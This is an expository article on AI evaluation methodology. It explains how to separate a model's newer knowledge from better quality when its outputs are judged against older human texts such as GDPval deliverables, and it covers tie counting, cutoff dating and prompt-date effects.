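# Separating newer knowledge from better quality when AI outputs are compared with older human texts

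## How time enters a comparison between a model and an older human text

One way to evaluate an AI system is to compare its work with a person's. In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads two answers to the same task and decides which is better, or that they tie. A side's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The method suits work that has no answer key, such as a legal brief, a market report or an encyclopedia article, because a judge can often tell which of two texts is better without being able to say in advance what a perfect one would contain.

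Human work is expensive to collect, so evaluators tend to collect a set of human texts or answers once and reuse it unchanged to judge later models. Such a set is a frozen human baseline. Because every model is compared with the same human work, an old model's score and a new model's score are comparable. But the baseline becomes dated. A market report that an analyst finished in 2024 contains nothing from 2025, while a model that writes its own version in late 2026 may draw on both years. If a judge prefers the model's report, the cause may be better analysis, two extra years of news, or both.

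A language model learns facts from a large collection of text, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, that collection contains nothing. Tests sometimes indicate a different date. Many models can also search the web while they work, so their answers can include facts published the same day. The information date of a text is the latest date from which its author, human or model, could have drawn facts. This is roughly the knowledge cutoff for a model without search and the day the model runs for one with search.

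### GDPval, a frozen baseline of professional work

The best-known comparison of this kind is OpenAI's benchmark GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, journalists and hotel concierges. Professionals with at least four years in the job, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the professional's finished work, such as a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The deliverables took an average of about seven hours each. The published scores come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

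Other professionals from the same occupation grade the deliverables. Each grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes this more simply, saying that the grader marks each AI deliverable as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each gold task three times and gave every attempt to three graders, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

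The researchers acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A more important limit here is that removing the author's name from a file does not hide the file's age. A deliverable that cites a price or a regulation from last month could not have come from a professional who finished the job a year ago.

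The way ties are counted can change a model's score substantially. A model with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses scores 40% if only wins count, 50% if ties count as wins, and 45% if each tie counts as half a win. The GDPval paper uses all three methods. Its headline result, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, counts wins plus ties. Its cost calculations use only wins, on which GPT-4o scored 12.5% and GPT-5 scored 39.0%. Its measure of agreement between graders, which came to 71%, uses the half-point method. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the public results, shows the wins-only rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. A difference between two published figures can therefore come entirely from how ties were counted.

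The same human deliverables serve for one model after another. In the original paper they faced seven models, from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in spring 2024, to GPT-5 of summer 2025. On a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the best model at roughly 74% wins plus ties. By April 2026 the figure had reached 84.9% for GPT-5.5, with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). That announcement mentions no new round of human work. The benchmark is still in use: OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, relates gains on GDPval to growth in business use of the company's models. (GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted from the same dataset, reports Elo points, a relative rating that comes from chess. Its scores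 are not win rates against the professionals.)

The paper's account of recruitment, training and quality control doesn't say when the human deliverables were produced. The researchers chose the occupations using wage data for May 2024, and OpenAI published the first results on 25 September 2025, so most of the deliverables presumably date from between then. Some of the content may be older, because OpenAI says the tasks are based partly on real work products that already existed. If GPT-5.5 was compared with the original deliverables, they were at least seven months old by then, and some may have been close to two years old.

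Models became much better at professional work over the period in which the score rose from 47.6% to 84.9%, so the rise need not be mainly an effect of dates. GDPval also has features, discussed below, that keep the effect of dates small, though we can't tell from the score alone how small it is.

### Four dates

Any comparison between a model and an earlier human text involves four dates. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* describes a GDPval prompt in which investment bankers had to produce a competitor landscape of last-mile delivery, which is carrying parcels from a depot to the customer's door. The example below uses this task, with invented dates and events.

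| Date | What fixes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human information date | When the person stopped gathering facts | June 2024 |
| Model information date | The knowledge cutoff or, with search, the day of the run | November 2026, with search |
| Task date | The date that the prompt states or implies | Not stated |
| Judging date | When the judge reads the two texts | December 2026 |

Suppose the banker's report treats two delivery firms as the main rivals in the market and devotes a page to their competition. In March 2025 the firms merge. The model finds the merger on the web and describes a single large company. A judge in December 2026 picks the model's report because the model had later information and its report matches the market, even if the banker's analysis of every other firm is sharper.

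If the prompt had said "as of June 2024" and both reports had stayed the same, the merged company would be a mistake, because no such company existed on that date, and the banker should win. Without a date in the prompt, each author took "the market" to mean the market at the time of writing, so the two reports correctly answered different questions.

Some tasks avoid this problem by specifying the dates. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual rules, she gets a tax break on the gain only if she lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Both closing dates qualify, but she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. An AI agent assessed both dates correctly but left out that deadline. A judge can attribute the omission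 to poor judgement with some confidence, because the task sets the dates and later news could not have helped any author.

The judging date can matter even when both authors had the same information. If the searching model is replaced with one that has no search and a cutoff of June 2024, both reports describe two rival firms, the banker's in a page and the model's in a line. A judge in July 2024 may consider the banker's page the best part of either report. By December 2026 that page is out of date, because the merger ended the rivalry in 2025, and the model's thinner report contains less that could be wrong. A December judge who had never heard of the merger would still rule as the July judge did, so the judge's knowledge also affects the result. Raters' standards can also drift over the years for reasons unrelated to the news, and that drift needs a separate correction.

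### The bias runs in both directions

A model that can search the web usually has a time advantage over an older human text. Patwardhan and colleagues enabled web search for the OpenAI models in GDPval, so those models could read whatever was online on the day of the run, while the professionals had only what was available when they did the work. A model running with search in 2026 has access to two more years of facts than the writer of a 2024 text had, but it gains little if it searches badly or not at all.

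A model without search can also have older information than the human writer. GPT-4o came out in spring 2024, and the training data for that release ended before then. If GPT-4o, with search off, is compared with a professional's report from the summer of 2025, the professional has more than a year of events that the model cannot report. A judge who prefers the human text may be rewarding its later date, in which case the win rate understates how well the model uses the information it has.

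The human results in a published chart can easily be newer than the models. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), an article from the data company Mercor, compares 12 junior accountants with AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The accountants averaged about 37% accuracy, which the chart shows as a horizontal line across the whole period. GPT-4o scores near zero, OpenAI's o3 crosses the line in spring 2025, GPT-5 reaches about 69%, and Claude Opus 5 scores at or near 100%. Mercor measured accuracy on well-defined tasks rather than preference, so a newer text has less chance to impress a judge. But the chart compares people hired for an October 2026 article with older models whose training ended years earlier. On any task that depended on a recent accounting rule, those models would lose points because of their age.

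Without search, models with cutoffs earlier than the human texts have a handicap, and models with later cutoffs have an advantage. A chart of successive models can include both, which lowers the left end of the curve and raises the right end, so progress looks steeper than it was. This distortion should be modest in the first GDPval paper, at least among OpenAI's own models, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 could both look up recent facts with web search. It becomes a more serious worry when someone combines those scores with results from a year later. Splitting a win rate into a part due to information and a part due to quality takes extra comparisons and a calculation beyond a single score against a frozen baseline.

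### Why supplied files reduce the problem

How much a model's newer knowledge matters depends on where the facts in its answer have to come from. At one extreme, *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), a study of reading effort, gave a model the full text of each human article and had it rewrite the article. The instructions told it to keep the information but let it change the wording. The 496 resulting pairs contain nearly the same facts, so a newer cutoff can add almost nothing. But this design tests only the writing, because the human author has already done the research, a large part of most professional work.

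Many GDPval tasks come close to this. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a procedure for booking guest houses. The request includes one document that lists the steps and another that contains the screenshots. These two files contain everything the procedure needs, so knowledge from the 2026 web would add nothing. According to the conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, reviewers also checked that another member of the occupation could complete each task with the context provided.

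Reference files give only partial protection. About 68% of the tasks required at least one, and a few gold tasks cannot be done without the internet, such as one that involves finding and downloading music. Files also fix the facts of a case more firmly than the rules of a profession. An accountant who works from a client's 2024 records still applies tax law from memory or a handbook, and that law may have changed by the time a model does the same job.

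The graders' written reasons suggest that facts seldom decided a GDPval comparison. In the breakdown for four leading models, factual errors by the model appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of samples, and missing required content in 3.8% to 8.2%. Broken formatting and missing deliverables accounted for much of the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, but the breakdown covers only faults in the models' work. Measuring the effect of newer knowledge would require knowing how often a model won because the professional's deliverable had gone out of date, which the breakdown does not record.

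Open research is much less protected from the effects of time. An author describing the competitors in last-mile delivery has to find out which firms exist, what they charge and who owns them, and any of those facts can change within months. A later author also has better sources for the earlier period, because annual reports, court rulings and corrections appear after the events they describe. So even if the prompt says "as of June 2024", a 2026 model has an advantage because it can read what people later established about June 2024.

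Encyclopedia writing is the most exposed to this problem. An article on a living politician, a drug or a programming language comes with no source files and usually no stated date, and readers expect it to be right on the day they open it. Its task date is therefore the day each reader opens it, but a frozen copy of the human article is never updated. An editor who wrote an excellent article in 2024 would, if asked in 2026, have added the election result or the new drug trial in a few minutes. A judge who compares the frozen copy with a model's new article will count those missing sentences against the editor.

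## Deciding what the win rate should measure

Whether the judge is right to count those missing sentences against the editor depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing which article to publish today should count them. Someone who wants to know whether the model researches and writes better than the editor should not. An evaluator may have any of three questions in mind:

- Which text serves a reader better today?
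- Which author did better work with the same information?
- How much of the model's advantage with today's reader comes from newer information?

These questions call for different pairs of texts, so the evaluator has to choose one question before collecting any judgements. Statisticians call the quantity that a score should estimate the estimand. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the idea to AI agents and warns against treating a ranking under one estimand as a ranking under another. On one benchmark in that paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when experts judged which runs succeeded, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model judged them. Similarly, a model can be a better choice than a human author for today's reader and still be the weaker writer when both have the same information.

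### When being up to date is part of quality

A tenant who wants to know how much notice a landlord must give needs the current law. A clear, well-organised guide to last year's rule could lead her to miss a deadline. For her, currency (whether the text is still true and complete) is a large part of the guide's quality, and an evaluator who removed it from the comparison would be measuring something of little use to her.

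Medical evidence is similar. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. McLennan, Dyer and colleagues' review of ways to prevent falls covers evidence up to 28 October 2025. It replaces versions from 2010, 2012 and 2018. But a later date does not always mean a different answer. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a 2010 paper on Cochrane's pregnancy and childbirth reviews, cites findings that only 3% to 9% of updated reviews changed their results and conclusions. An evaluator interested in usefulness should therefore give credit for new facts that would change what the reader does, but little credit for a recent date alone.

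The score should not reward newer knowledge when the claim is about skill in research or writing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the design of AI benchmarks, distinguishes several ways a test can fail to measure what its makers intend. A test lacks content validity if it leaves out an important aspect of what it should measure, as a test of legal guides would if it ignored changes in the law. It lacks discriminant validity if its results also depend on something unrelated. A measure of writing skill has this fault if giving a model newer facts raises its score even though it writes no better.

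One project can contain both sorts of comparison. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested an AI workflow called otto-SR. In one phase, otto-SR screened citations from existing reviews and found 96.7% of the relevant articles, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers. The pool of citations was fixed, so newer studies could not help either side, and the result is evidence about skill. In another phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. All the valid additions are useful to a doctor reading today, but the higher total is ambiguous evidence of better searching, because an updated search can also find studies that did not exist at the time of the original searches.

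In forecasting, language models lost their advantage over people when both had matching information. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares the models with people on the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. On questions that resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the training data could have contained the answers. The models averaged 0.11 on these and the people 0.232, even though the researchers had told the models to ignore what they knew of later events. On questions that resolved after the cutoffs, the models scored 0.24 and the people 0.243. The human scores hardly changed, so the later questions were about as difficult as the earlier ones.

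### The two-by-two comparison

To separate newer information from better work, an evaluator has to vary the cutoff date of the human's information independently of the model's. This requires two versions of each human text, the original and one updated with what has happened since. It also requires running the same model under two conditions, once with information up to the present and once with only what was available when the human stopped gathering facts.

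In the delivery example, the banker's updated report would cover the merger, while the date-limited model would still write about two rival firms. Pairing each condition of the model with each form of the human text gives four cells. The win rates below are invented and count each tie as half a win, with log-odds in brackets.

| | Original human text | Updated human text |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 68% (0.75) | 57% (0.28) |
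| Date-limited model | 55% (0.20) | 44% (−0.24) |

Every cell must use the same model, tasks, judges, judging instructions and assessment date. If an evaluator used a 2024 model as the date-limited version of a 2026 model, the difference between the rows would include two years of progress in AI as well as two years of news.

The log-odds of a win rate *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). At 68%, the model wins 68 times for every 32 losses, a ratio of 2.125, which gives log-odds of 0.75. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower win rates have negative log-odds. The conversion helps because percentages are squeezed together near 0 and 100. An increase of 0.55 in log-odds raises a win rate of 50% to 63%, but raises a win rate of 90% only to 94%.

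Evaluators must first decide how to count ties. Under the half-win rule used here, which *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) states formally, the earlier example of 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses has log-odds of −0.20. The log-odds are −0.41 if only wins count and 0 if ties count as wins. That range is nearly as wide as the effect of dates in the table, so using different rules in different cells could ruin the comparison.

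A study that compares an up-to-date model with a frozen human baseline usually reports only the top-left cell, where the model's lead is 0.75. In the two cells where the dates match, the lead is 0.20 when both sides have old information and 0.28 when both have current information. Matching the dates therefore lowers the model's win rate from more than two-thirds to about 55% to 57%.

The rest of the raw lead, 0.47 to 0.55, comes from the difference in dates. The lead falls by 0.55 when the model is limited to the banker's old information (0.75 − 0.20), and by 0.47 when the banker's text is updated (0.75 − 0.28). Newer information therefore helped the model slightly more than it helped the human text. Perhaps this is because the model could plan its whole report around the merger, while the banker added a page to a finished one. Or limiting the model's information may also have damaged its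 work in some unrelated way, such as by leaving it with fewer search results, in which case 0.55 overstates the value of newer facts.

Newer information helped the model almost equally against both human texts. It added 0.55 to the model's log-odds of winning against the original and 0.52 against the updated version, from −0.24 to 0.28. The difference between these gains, about 0.03, is the interaction. Near an even contest, 0.03 is less than one percentage point. Measured in percentages, there is no interaction, because the model's win rate rises by exactly 13 points against each text.

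A large interaction would be a bigger problem. Suppose the date-limited model had won only 30% of its comparisons with the updated texts. Newer information would still be worth 0.55 against the originals, but 1.13 against the updated versions, perhaps because the banker's revision put the merger on the first page, where judges would easily notice that the model hadn't mentioned it. No single number would describe the value of newer information, so the evaluator should publish all four results.

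With the table complete, the evaluator can answer each of the original questions. If today's reader would otherwise get the old text unchanged, the relevant win rate is 68%. If a publisher would pay to update the text first, it is 57%. When both sides have the same information, the model wins 55% with old facts and 57% with current ones. Newer information contributes 0.47 to 0.55 in log-odds, or roughly two-thirds of the raw lead. The log-odds figure is safer to report than the share, which can exceed 100%. If the date-limited model had won only 45% against the original texts, newer information would account for 127% of the lead, which is arithmetically correct but hard to interpret.

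### Why comparing many models cannot replace this design

Using existing scores would take less work. An evaluator could collect the win rates of twenty models against the same human texts and fit a regression, a formula that predicts each model's log-odds of winning from its capability and its knowledge cutoff. However, the coefficient on the cutoff would be hard to interpret as the effect of newer information, because newer models tend to be both more capable and better informed about recent events.

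Developers' stated training cutoffs illustrate this. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of models' cutoffs, lists August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a benchmark of predictions about household finances, gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. Paleka, Goel and colleagues observed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that cutoffs were also moving closer to release dates, so new models were being released with fresher information.

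Suppose three models have cutoffs a year apart, each is one step more capable than the last, and their log-odds of beating the human texts are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Each step of capability could add 0.30 and newer information nothing, or each year of newer information could add 0.30 and capability nothing. A contribution of 0.15 from each fits equally well. In general, if capability rises by *k* steps a year, each step adds *b* and each year of information adds *c*, the scores rise by *bk* + *c* a year. We can estimate that sum from the scores, but we can't separate *bk* from *c*. Adding a fourth model that is one step more capable, has a cutoff a year later and scores 1.10 wouldn't help, because it would fit all three explanations.

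Researchers have met this problem in practice. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score the same earnings calls and asked whether different cutoffs explained the models' disagreements. They describe a model's cutoff as "almost perfectly collinear with the model itself". *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compares OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and cannot separate gains in capability from the effects of more recent training. It calls the problem intrinsic because outsiders cannot run controlled training experiments on a company's models. The roughly linear improvement over time that Patwardhan and colleagues report on GDPval could in principle also come partly from more recent training, although the files supplied with the tasks make a large effect of this kind less likely.

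Capability and training cutoff are not perfectly correlated, since models of different sizes can share a cutoff, and an analyst might use such models to separate the two effects. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models know successive versions of Python code libraries, and included three sizes of Qwen3.5 trained on the same data. When the models had to name functions that had changed between versions of the library PyTorch, the smallest was right 31.9% of the time and the largest 50.3%. All three lost accuracy at almost the same rate towards the newest versions. This comparison isolates the effect of size within one family, but the evaluator also needs models of equal capability with different cutoffs, which are much harder to find. Cipollone and colleagues credit scale and newer data together for the performance of GPT-5.5, which handled the changing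 functions most consistently.

The stated cutoff is also a poor measure of what knowledge a model can use. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models can tell whether citations are real. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than a Google Pro model with a comparable cutoff, so the paper attributes the Pro model's better result to its later stages of training. It concludes that whether a model can reliably recall a fact it saw in training matters as much as the cutoff.

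Time does not affect all models equally. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models from 2023 and 2024, reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 62% of questions about events from before its release, but 39% of those about events from July and August 2024. The much weaker LLaMA-2-7B fell from 27% to 24%. Stronger models start from higher accuracy, so theirs can fall further, and a regression with a single coefficient for time would misdescribe both models.

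Comparing the same model across dates works better. Two of the seven models in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study had cutoffs in the middle of the year the earnings calls came from. The researchers compared each of these models' scores before and after its cutoff, and used the other five to control for changes that affected every model. DeepSeek's average distance from the consensus, about 0.46, rose by only 0.02 after its cutoff, and Qwen's did not change measurably. The researchers concluded that cutoffs did not explain the disagreement. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by contrast, GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its own cutoff, on a different date. These results are compatible because everything needed to score an earnings call is in the transcript, while having read the outcome helps a forecaster a great deal.

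Existing models can sometimes provide a similar test if the evaluator sorts the questions by date. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Of 2,294 questions, 1,150 resolved before both models' cutoffs, 664 resolved after both, and 480 resolved between them, so only the newer model could have seen the answers to those 480. If the newer model's lead is larger on these questions than on the others, the difference estimates how much later information contributed. For Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, only 51 of 2,999 questions resolved between the cutoffs, too few for a precise estimate. The two-by-two design uses the same principle but also updates the human texts, which a comparison between models leaves out.

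### What one or two cells can support

Four cells need about four times as much judging as one, and the updated human texts may cost more than the judging. These updates often do not exist, even in a field where people value them, so most evaluators will have to pay for them or do without. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, 63.3% of 8,141 Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions had no update. Among the rest, the median time to an update was 57.3 months, almost five years.

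An evaluator who can only compare the current model with the original texts learns which one today's readers should prefer. If newer information never makes the model's work worse, the result is also an upper limit on the win rate the model would have with equal information. In the example the limit is 0.75, so the model could still be much better than the human or worse. A loss would be more informative, because a model that loses to an older text despite having two more years of news is probably not the better writer.

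To support a claim about skill, it is better to fund one of the comparisons in which the dates match. Comparing the date-limited model with the original text requires no new human work, and its 55% win rate reflects the information available when the human wrote. Comparing the current model with the updated text gives 57%, which is also useful to today's reader. Neither result shows how much newer information contributed to a headline figure of 68%.

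Comparing the date-limited model with the updated text is seldom worth doing alone. A clear win for the model would be impressive, given its older facts. But the 44% win rate in the example could come from worse work, older facts, or both.

If the budget covers only two cells, the best choice is usually to compare the current and date-limited models with the original human texts. This requires one more set of model outputs and one more round of judging, and it measures both the model's lead on equal information (0.20) and the contribution of newer facts (0.55). It does not show whether the model would keep the same lead if it and the human writer both had current information. If the evaluator doubts that the model can be held to the earlier date, updating the human texts is a better use of the money. Comparing the current model with both the original and updated texts gives a lead of 0.28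 on equal information and an effect of 0.47 from the human text's age. Running only the two matched cells gives a firmer estimate of skill but does not measure the effect of newer information.

Huang labels a comparison "unsupported" when it depends on a cell with no data, unless the analyst adds an assumption to fill the gap. The obvious assumption in this design is that there is no interaction. An evaluator who had run every cell except the date-limited model against the updated text could then estimate the missing cell as 0.20 + 0.28 − 0.75 = −0.27, or 43%. This is close to the table's 44% only because the interaction is small. Running the missing cell on a sample of the tasks would reveal a large interaction, but sampling error would probably hide one as small as 0.03.

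## Establishing what each side could have known

All of these designs depend on the information dates of the human author and the model. Few documents state either date exactly, but an evaluator can usually narrow each to a range of weeks or months.

### Dating the human text

The publication date is the easiest to find, but it often overstates what the authors could have known, because they finish their research before editing and review begin. A label, such as the year in a conference's name, can mislead even more. As Ghosh, Saim and Jiang note in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), reviewers for the 2021 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference, wrote their reviews in 2020. An evaluator who dated those reviews to 2021 would credit the reviewers with months of knowledge they did not have.

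Some texts state when the research ended, as the Cochrane review on falls does. For others, the information date is no earlier than the newest source cited and no later than publication. If the banker's newest source is an article from 12 June 2024 and the bank released the report on 20 August, the information date lies between those two dates. Uncited facts, such as a share price, a job title or a software version, can narrow the range, as can the author's drafts or memory. One late citation is weak evidence about the rest of the text, because an editor may have added it to a single paragraph just before publication.

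Web pages with a revision history are easier to date. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article with the time of each edit, so an evaluator can retrieve the text as it stood on a chosen day. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, collecting monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. To establish the information date, the evaluator needs the last edit that changed a fact, because someone who corrected a comma yesterday probably did not check the whole article. Each section may need a separate date, since an article on a politician can report last week's election above an account of her policies that nobody has edited since 2022.

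Recording the whole range is better than picking its midpoint. If nothing relevant to the delivery market happened between 12 June and 20 August, the uncertainty does not affect the comparison. If two firms merged in July, the evaluator should ask the banker or leave the task out. For GDPval, the public evidence leaves a range of more than a year, which is too wide for any task that depends on a recently changed rule.

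### Dating the model

The developer's stated cutoff is the natural starting point, but some developers publish none. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on recent changes in German law. They left out DeepSeek's models because they could find no reliable source for the cutoff. Other developers publish more than one date. AI21 Labs, for example, has given both March and August 2024 for Jamba Large 1.7.

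Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge actually matches, and measured it separately for each source of text. A model's knowledge of the tax code may date from 2022 even if its developer advertises the model as current to 2023.

Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* words a probability *p*ᵢ, based on the words before it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Familiar texts have lower perplexity. The researchers calculated the average perplexity of each month's versions of the Wikipedia articles, after discarding the most extreme 2.5% of values at either end. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

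For three models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, the lowest month was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama it was mid-2019, although that model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions older than 2023. Recent crawls of the web still pick up many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software meant to remove duplicates also missed copies with trivial differences, such as extra spaces or different citation numbers.

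An effective cutoff of this kind is the date the model matches best, which can be earlier than the date of the latest facts it learned. RedPajama was also trained on the 2023 copy, so it may have learned some facts from 2022. The method also works only for models whose developers make available the probabilities assigned to each word.

### How LLMLagBench finds training boundaries

*LLMLagBench* needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. The researchers, at the University of Lodz, proceeded as follows:

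1. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those that covered the same story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles.
2. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They kept one on the date of an actor's death and rejected one on the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.
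3. They put every question to each model, with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where necessary.
4. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On 500 questions its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).
5. They put the grades in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find the dates at which the average changed abruptly.

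PELT divides the series into segments so that the grades in each segment lie close to that segment's average, and it adds a penalty for every extra division. Suppose eight grades in date order are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their average is 1, and the squared deviations from it add up to 6. Splitting the series in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared deviations then add up to 1.5. The split reduces the total by 4.5, so PELT keeps it if the penalty is less than 4.5. A model can have several such breaks or none.

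The table compares the dates that PELT found with the developer's stated cutoff and the date the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks found by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
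| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years earlier than OpenAI's. The developers' dates are better, but a model's knowledge of events can be weaker for a long period before the stated date. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on news events up to late 2024, and its scores then dropped sharply, which fits xAI's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its stated cutoff is close to the second drop, but its scores had already been noticeably lower for almost two years.

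The researchers suggest that such early breaks come from separate stages of training. That may be true of some models, but eleven models from nine companies have their first break at either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same fortnight. A change in the questions, or in how much news was available on the web for training, seems more likely to explain at least part of the drop.

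Refusals make the later breaks harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after December 2024. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if it has read about some of them, so a low score doesn't prove ignorance. Guessing can make a model look better informed than it is. A model has a 50% chance of naming the winner of a tennis semi-final it knows nothing about. Prior and colleagues found a stronger form of this problem when they tested GPT-5.1 without search on recent amendments. It reached the correct legal outcome 40% of the time, but none of its 115 answers earned full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the outcomes alone overstated what the model knew.

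News questions can also give the wrong date for a specialist subject. The Lodz researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B about lead levels in the blood of factory workers, and it relied on older US standards without mentioning an EU limit from February 2024. An evaluator comparing texts on workplace safety should therefore write dated questions on that subject. Each question should ask for a hard-to-guess name, figure or date, and the set should cover the months before and after the human author's information date.

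The evaluator may need two dates for the same model. To claim that the model had at least as much information as the human author, the evaluator should use the date up to which it reliably answers questions on the subject. To claim that the model had no later information than the author, the evaluator should use the latest plausible date, which is the stated cutoff or the last period in which the model does better than guessing, whichever is later. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B is compared with a text researched up to June 2024, its stated cutoff suggests that the model and the author had roughly equally recent information, but the date LLMLagBench found implies that the author had about nine months of extra news.

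### Search logs and the date in the prompt

A model with search has no single information date, because each answer depends on what the model looked up. In the German study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned full marks for applying the right version of the law on 5% of the questions about recent amendments without search and on 56% with it. GPT-5.1 rose only from 14% to 17%. Both models could choose when to search.

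For each answer, the evaluator should save the search queries, the address and date of each page, the time of retrieval and the text the model received. The answer's information date is the model's training date or the date of the newest information in that text, whichever is later. The evaluator needs the saved text because a page with an old date may include later edits, and the website may change the page again before anyone checks it.

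A less obvious date comes from the software that runs the model. It often inserts the current date into the system prompt, a block of text that many models receive before the user's request. An evaluator who repeats an experiment a week later may therefore send a different prompt without knowing it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of this by giving six open models questions from four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. The correct answers did not depend on the date, and the researchers fixed every other setting, so that running a model twice with the same date produced identical text.

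The experiment used 96 questions and nine dates between 2024 and 2026 for each combination of model and benchmark. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, with a maximum of 23.7%. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed at once. Overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points because most switches cancelled out.

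The effect on pairwise comparisons may be larger, because a judge can prefer one of two correct answers. For most of the models, the final answer was worded differently under two dates more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, compare a model's answers to the same instruction under two plausible dates, and counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Where the answers differed, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. These preferences should largely cancel over many tasks, as the accuracy changes did, but the result on a single task could depend on the day the model was run.

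None of the eleven evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. The eleven include AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, which use LLM judges to compare answers. The researchers also checked 16 published papers that used models with an automatic date. None reported the date, though 13 named the computer chip. The study covers fairly small open models, so its percentages may not hold for the strongest ones. The researchers recommend setting the date explicitly, saving it with every output and reporting it, which takes almost no effort.

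The date in the prompt also matters in the two-by-two design. If the prompt is dated November 2026 for the current model and June 2024 for the date-limited model, part of the difference between their outputs may come from the stated date rather than from newer facts. Running one condition with both dates on a sample of tasks would show how large that part is. Changing the date in the prompt does not remove anything the model has learned.

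### When the model has already read the human text

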